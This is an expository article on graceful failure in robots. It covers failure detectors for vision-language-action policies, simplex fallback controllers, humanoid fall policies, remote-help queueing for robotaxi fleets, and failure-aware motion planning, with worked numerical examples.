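Graceful failure means failing in a way that limits harm and keeps whatever function can safely be kept, whereas J-PARC and the camera-fault repairs are meant to finish the task. The robotaxis that waited at San Francisco's dark traffic lights were following a plan to stop and request help when uncertain, but the streets jammed when hundreds of them did this at once.

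A robot can limit the harm from a failure if it notices trouble in time, switches to a simpler controller or gets help from a person. Designers can also plan its movements so that a failure at any moment would do little damage.

### Reading a policy's internal signals

Just before a VLA outputs its actions, the last layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these numbers often differ between successful and failing runs, and that the difference is similar across tasks. The researchers trained a small network to turn them into a failure score. In the simpler of two versions, the score at step t is

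sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

where e₁ to eₜ are the lists of numbers so far, g is the small network, and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. It needs to know only whether each run failed, not when. The calculation adds less than a millisecond.

The score can also build up in a normal run, so the alarm threshold changes over time:

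δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at step t, and hₜ is a margin. The researchers make the margin wide enough that a chosen share of successful runs, say 90%, stays below the threshold throughout. This is a form of conformal prediction, the statistical method behind KnowNo's guarantee. If new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, at most 10% of successful runs will trigger a false alarm.

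The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, and it doesn't mean that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. Suppose 5% of runs fail and the detector catches 70% of them, with false alarms in 10% of the successful runs. In that case, 1,000 runs would produce 35 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about 27% of the alarms would be correct.

The table shows how well the score separated failed runs from successful ones. Each figure is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50.

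| | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four set-ups | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Real Franka Panda arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

The real-arm test used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The score on new tasks was 64.2, which is not much better than guessing. This result matters most because people buy a general-purpose robot to do things its developers never tried. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. On new tasks, false alarms also exceeded the chosen limit in three of the five set-ups.

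In one simulated set-up, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The arm had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably recognising a task or starting scene that the policy handles badly. Warning this early is valuable because nothing has broken yet, but it is a different ability from noticing that a cup is slipping.

Changed conditions can make the alarm threshold unreliable. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real robot arm with clutter, unfamiliar objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. It used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. With the π0 model, SAFE scored 0.41, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. Training the detector and setting its threshold with cluttered scenes and reworded instructions raised its score to 0.54.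 With another model, π0-FAST, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, while calling every run a failure would have scored 0.77.

When failures are common, a detector that always raises an alarm can get a high F1 score, though nobody would want a robot that always stopped. Still, a threshold set in tidy scenes evidently works poorly in messy ones.

A later detector combines two signals of failure. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that checking whether successive chunks of actions agree works well when a robot moves jerkily, while unusual internal signals are better at revealing a robot that keeps retrying the same movement. Combining the two was more reliable across tasks than using either alone, including with π0.5.

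### Judging success from a recording

A vision-language model can instead judge from a recording whether an attempt succeeded. The same detector can work with many robots because it doesn't need access to the policy. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It is a separate project from Nguyen and colleagues' simulator of the same name.

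The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes recognised, so guessing gives 0.5. All five detectors built for robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

The models did well when they could judge the result by which object had moved, but badly when success depended on contact, as with a peg that stops just short of its hole. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. In unclear cases they tended to report success, so a robot that relied on them might leave a stove on because the knob looked turned. Longer reasoning didn't correct this tendency, and cropping the recording to the relevant area improved the best model by only about two percentage points.

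*FAER* (2026) also found that vision-language models missed many failures. By contrast, *RoboFailRing* (2026) reports that a system that compares new attempts with stored examples had an 80% average success rate at detecting unfamiliar failures in simulation.

Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. *F4R* (2026) tested several newer models on the harder problem of identifying a failure's cause, and the best, GPT-5.6-Terra, was right 65.4% of the time. That accuracy is too low for choosing a repair without a further check.

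### Alarms that come too late or too often

Even a correct alarm is useful only if the robot can still do something about the problem. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this by saving the complete state of a simulation every eight or ten steps. They could then return to a state saved before a failure and try different responses from there. In one response the policy continued, while in the other the arm first followed a fixed script of pausing, putting down anything it seemed to be holding, and backing away.

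OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of the runs on altered LIBERO tasks. By the study's cautious estimate, only 14 of these failed runs had a saved moment from which continuing would succeed at least half the time. Allowing the script as an alternative to continuing raised the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, even a perfectly timed alarm would not have given either response a good chance of completing the task. In some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely.

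The robot can also stop and start again, but needless restarts cost time. If a detector catches every failure immediately, stopping pays off as long as its false-alarm rate stays below

f* = p/(1 − p) × L/C

where p is the share of runs that fail, L the time saved by stopping a failing run, and C the time lost by stopping a good one, including the new attempt. Suppose one run in ten fails and L is a fifth of C. Then f* = 0.1/0.9 × 0.2, or about 2.2%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated limits of 2.0–3.3% for their own set-ups. None of the real monitors they tested beat a policy of never intervening, although most looked good by the usual measures of accuracy and timing.

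These limits are strict because the calculation counts only the time lost to a failure. If a timely stop also prevented damage worth twice as much as a needless stop, L/C would rise from 0.2 to 2.2 and the acceptable false-alarm rate to about 24%, with C unchanged. A warehouse robot sorting soft parcels and a home robot carrying glasses may therefore need different alarm settings even if they run the same policy.

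### Handing over to a simpler controller

A robot that detects a problem also needs a safer action to switch to. The simplex architecture pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a VLA, with a simpler one that engineers have verified. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a decision module switches to the simple controller if the capable one's actions may become unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose predefined backup manoeuvre rolls an aircraft and pulls it up to stop it from flying into the ground.

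The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in which it can do so recoverable. Some states are unrecoverable even though nothing has gone wrong yet, because a moving machine needs time and space to stop.

For example, suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a glass shelf at v = 2 metres per second and can brake at a = 2 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

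v²/(2a) = 4/4 = 1.0 metre

If the decision module checks the distance every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks. It therefore has to start braking when it is still 1.2 metres away. If the switch comes at d = 0.8 metres, the brakes can work perfectly and the robot will still hit the shelf at

√(v² − 2ad) = √(4 − 3.2) ≈ 0.9 metres per second

Slow diagnosis has the same effect as late checking. If the robot needed another half second to analyse a camera image before braking, it would have to start that analysis 2.2 metres away. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis is meant to prevent. Action chunks can add more delay because, as *VLA-Corrector* (2026) points out, the robot may continue outdated movements until the policy plans again. The decision module therefore has to be able to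 interrupt a chunk.

For vehicles, engineers can calculate the danger fairly directly. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a program that calculates everywhere a car could go within a short time. The program switches to the safety controller if that area overlaps an obstacle or an area another car could reach.

The guarantee depends on how accurately engineers describe the recoverable states. If they draw the boundary too generously, the system switches to the simple controller too late, and if they draw it too tightly, the system switches unnecessarily. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes this difficulty for several versions of the method.

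Deciding when to switch to a fallback controller is harder in a kitchen than on a road. A car's stopping distance depends mostly on its speed, its brakes and the road surface, but whether a robot can still save a slipping cup depends on the cup, its contents and how the fingers are touching it. A simplex design can reliably enforce limits on speed or distance if the sensors work. Adding a learned detector like SAFE may catch more problems, but the decision to switch is then no longer verified, even if the fallback controller is.

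### Holding still, backing away or falling well

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four fallbacks for a hazard that depends on how close the robot comes to a battery's two terminals: holding still, backing away, and two methods that changed the policy's command as little as possible. Compared with backing away, holding still reduced task success by 28–30 percentage points without measurably reducing the hazard. The two methods that minimized changes to the command had hazard rates 9–14 and 15–33 percentage points higher than backing away, probably because the robot kept moving near the edge of the dangerous zone.

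A robot can back away only if it knows that the space behind it is free. *Physical AI* recommends a sequence of fallbacks that starts with whatever the robot can do without the failed part. If the wrist camera freezes, for example, the arm could retrace its last movements using its joint readings.

What the gripper does during a stop also matters, because cutting the power could make it drop what it is holding. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a system whose responses range from slowing down to holding still. When it holds still, it stops the arm but repeats the last gripper command, so a gripper closed around a glass stays closed.

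For a humanoid in the middle of a flip, holding still would mean a crash. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained two fallback policies, one that abandons the flip and tries to land on its feet, and one that falls in a way that protects the head and hands. Learned predictors estimate, 50 times a second, how likely the robot is to avoid a fall over the next moments. The robot follows this rule:

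- If the score for the flip is above 0.2, continue.
- If not, and the score for landing on its feet is above 0.87, abandon the flip.
- Otherwise, fall protectively.

The robot can move down this list during a flip but not back up. In simulation, under the strongest disturbances, a Unitree G1 hit its head in 62% of runs with the normal policy, 17% with the landing policy and 4% with the protective fall. The comparison is rough because the runs may not have started from the same point in the flip. Ju and colleagues also tested the complete system on a real LimX Oli humanoid.

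The threshold of 0.2 lets the robot carry on even when a fall looks likely. The researchers chose it so that no more than 1% of good flips would end early. This threshold suits a robot performing alone on a mat, but a higher one would seem better near people, even though the robot would abandon more flips. The two fallbacks are also learned policies, so they lack the proof that a simplex design requires for its backup. A fully verified fallback may be hard to build for balancing robots, which need working software just to stay upright.

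### Asking for help within capacity

A robot can also hand its problem to a person, as long as somebody is free. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 400 requests an hour and

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds of work per hour

An hour has 3,600 seconds, so on average 3.3 staff are busy. Four people would still be too few, because requests come in clusters. If requests arrive at random and some answers take longer than others, standard queueing formulas show that about two thirds of the cars would have to wait with four people on duty, and about 2% with eight.

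If a blackout makes each car send a request every five minutes, the city's cars send 160 requests a minute, which would keep 80 people busy. The 70 staff on duty can answer 140 a minute, so the queue grows by 20 a minute while requests keep arriving at that rate.

They can't do so for long, because a waiting car isn't driving up to new junctions. If each car drives for five minutes after an answer before it needs the next one, the queue levels off at about 30 cars, and each waits roughly 13 seconds. That would hardly matter. But suppose 50 of the 70 people are busy with other cities. The remaining 20 can answer 40 requests a minute, and the numbers settle like this:

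| | 70 staff | 20 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Cars driving | 700 | 200 |
| Cars getting an answer | 70 | 20 |
| Cars waiting | 30 | 580 |
| Average wait | 13 seconds | 14.5 minutes |

A company that has coped with a mild surge may have learned little about a severe one, because a shortage of one eighth is barely noticeable but a shortage of three quarters leaves most of the fleet stopped in the street.

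In practice, each assistant covers more cars than in this example. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At 30 seconds per answer, they could keep up only if each car requested help at most once every 21 minutes on average. The 70 include a US team that deals with emergency workers and the aftermath of collisions, so fewer are free for ordinary questions.

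Nobody outside the companies can tell how close they are to their limits. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of automated vehicles about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often their vehicles need help. His inquiry also compared connection delays between vehicles and staff. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. These delays are much shorter than the minutes a car can spend in a queue, but a median doesn't show how slow the worst connections are.

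Staff can also give bad advice. Senator Markey's office reports that every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

More staff to answer robots' requests for help would be useful, but few companies will pay for dozens of people to sit idle until the next blackout. Designers can also reduce the number of questions sent to staff, for instance by applying one answer to every car at the same junction. Each robot also needs a plan for when nobody answers, such as leaving the traffic lane after a minute, so tests of a help system should include runs in which staff never respond.

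### Planning for a failure that nobody sees coming

Detection, fallbacks and remote help are all useless if a motor dies without warning. Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing movements so that a sudden failure at any moment would do little harm. Their planner minimises

total cost = travel cost + w × Σ P × S

The sum covers every step of the route, every part of the robot or its load, and everything nearby that it could damage. P is the chance that a failure at that step would cause harm, S is the severity of that harm, and w sets how much safety counts compared with a short route.

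Suppose a robot has to carry a bottle of hot water across a kitchen. It can pass right beside a person at the counter or go around the table. To keep the example simple, each route has only one risky step.

| | Past the person | Around the table |
|---|---|---|
| Travel cost | 10 | 14 |
| P, chance of scalding if the bottle falls | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| S, severity | 10 | 10 |
| P × S | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total cost with w = 1 | 14 | 14.5 |
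| Total cost with w = 2 | 18 | 15 |

With w = 1 the robot takes the short route past the person, and with w = 2 it takes the detour. The choice changes at w ≈ 1.14, so whoever sets w is deciding how much extra walking to accept for a lower risk of scalding. If the robot were carrying cold water, S might be 1, and the robot would take the short route with either value of w.

To estimate P, Nguyen and colleagues measure how much the load's outline, seen from directly above, overlaps the outline of each object below it. They divide the area of overlap by the area of the load or of the object, whichever is smaller. If two fifths of a cup's outline lies over a large laptop, P is 0.4.

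The researchers tested the rule on four routes for a simulated arm that had to stack one object on another. Some objects on the table had a severity of 10 and others 2. The researchers ran each route 60 times, with a 25% chance that the arm would drop its load at a random moment, and recorded the average harm.

| Route | Travel cost | Predicted harm | Total cost, w = 1 | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
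| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The rule correctly identified the safest and the most harmful route. But with w = 1, the most harmful route had the lowest total cost. With w = 2, the planner would have chosen route 3, which was hardly longer and caused about a fourteenth of the harm.

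The predictions were poor for the routes in between. Route 1 was predicted to be slightly safer than route 3 but caused eight times as much harm. One reason may be that an object dropped from a moving arm doesn't fall straight down. A cup dropped from 80 centimetres by an arm moving at half a metre per second lands about 20 centimetres further on, and then it may roll. Chance probably also played a part, because each route had only about 15 drops.

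The observed and predicted figures also aren't on the same scale. The observed average of 5.6 over all runs means roughly 22 for each drop, but the most serious contact has a severity of 10, so a single drop must often have counted more than once.

### When the safer route makes failure more likely

Nguyen and colleagues' rule leaves out the chance that a failure happens at all. They explain that they treat failures as inevitable and undetectable, and so look only at the consequences. This works if a failure is equally likely on every route. Otherwise the planner should minimise

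travel cost + w × Σ F × P × S

where F is the chance of a failure at each step.

In the hot-water example, P × S is eight times as high beside the person, so the detour is less harmful unless it makes a spill more than eight times as likely. A somewhat longer walk wouldn't raise the risk that much, though a detour over a loose rug might.

The evaluation can't test the assumption, because every route had the same 25% chance of a drop, regardless of length. If the chance instead rose in proportion to the travel cost, with route 2 still at 25%, route 4 would have a 38% chance. Its observed harm would rise to about 0.41, and route 3's to about 0.42, so the extra travel on route 4 would reduce harm very little.

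The assumption is also doubtful for one of the study's own suggestions, holding a hot bottle out to the side when passing somebody. A 1.5-kilogram bottle puts a torque of about 4.4 newton-metres on the shoulder joint when held 30 centimetres from it, and about 10.3 newton-metres at 70 centimetres. A hot or worn joint might withstand the first load but fail under the second. To account for this, designers would need to know how often joints and grippers fail in each posture, which endurance runs could measure.

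The planner also needs information about what each thing in the room is and how easily it breaks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could estimate this from images. If the model mistook a sleeping cat for a cushion, the planner would route the hot water over the cat.

Despite these gaps, planning for harmless failure has an advantage over the other methods because it works even when nothing detects the failure. For example, a bottle of hot liquid that falls well away from people can't scald anyone, whatever caused the fall.

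### Stopping or carrying on

Engineers call the condition a machine should reach after a failure its safe state. For automated vehicles, the usual term is minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. Standing still is often the right choice, but the robot may have to go somewhere else first. In reduced form, stopping at once does less harm if

a + b × T < q × H

Here a is the harm done by the halt itself, b is the harm per minute while the robot stands there, and T is the number of minutes until somebody clears it away. The chance of an accident on the way to a better place is q, and the harm that accident would do is H.

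Suppose a robotaxi with a failing camera is in a traffic lane, 200 metres from a parking bay. In invented units, halting does no harm in itself, but each minute in the lane does 1 unit of harm. If help arrives in 5 minutes, stopping does 5 units. If driving to the bay carries a 1% chance of an accident that would do 300 units, the expected harm is 3, so driving on is slightly better. Outside a school, where an accident might do 1,000 units, the expected harm of driving on is 10, and the car should stop. But if 500 other cars have stopped and help takes half an hour, stopping does 30 units, and driving to the bay is better even outside the school.

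| | Stop at once | First reach a better place or posture |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A fenced factory cell | A traffic lane, a fire exit or a railway crossing |
| Load | Nothing, or something the gripper holds without power | A pan of hot oil, or a person being lifted |
| Balance | An arm with brakes on its joints | A humanoid in the middle of a step |
| Fleet | One machine with a fault of its own | Hundreds of machines with the same problem |

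The fleet is the easiest of these to overlook, because T depends on how many other machines have stopped. The operator can also make things worse by sending every car to the same car park.

The safe states in the right-hand column also help only if the robot can still reach them. A car whose cameras have all failed can't find a parking bay, and an arm with a failed shoulder joint can't put down a pan. Designers have to work out which safe states remain available after each kind of fault, then inject that fault under a realistic load and in a realistic location, and check that the robot reaches one of those states.
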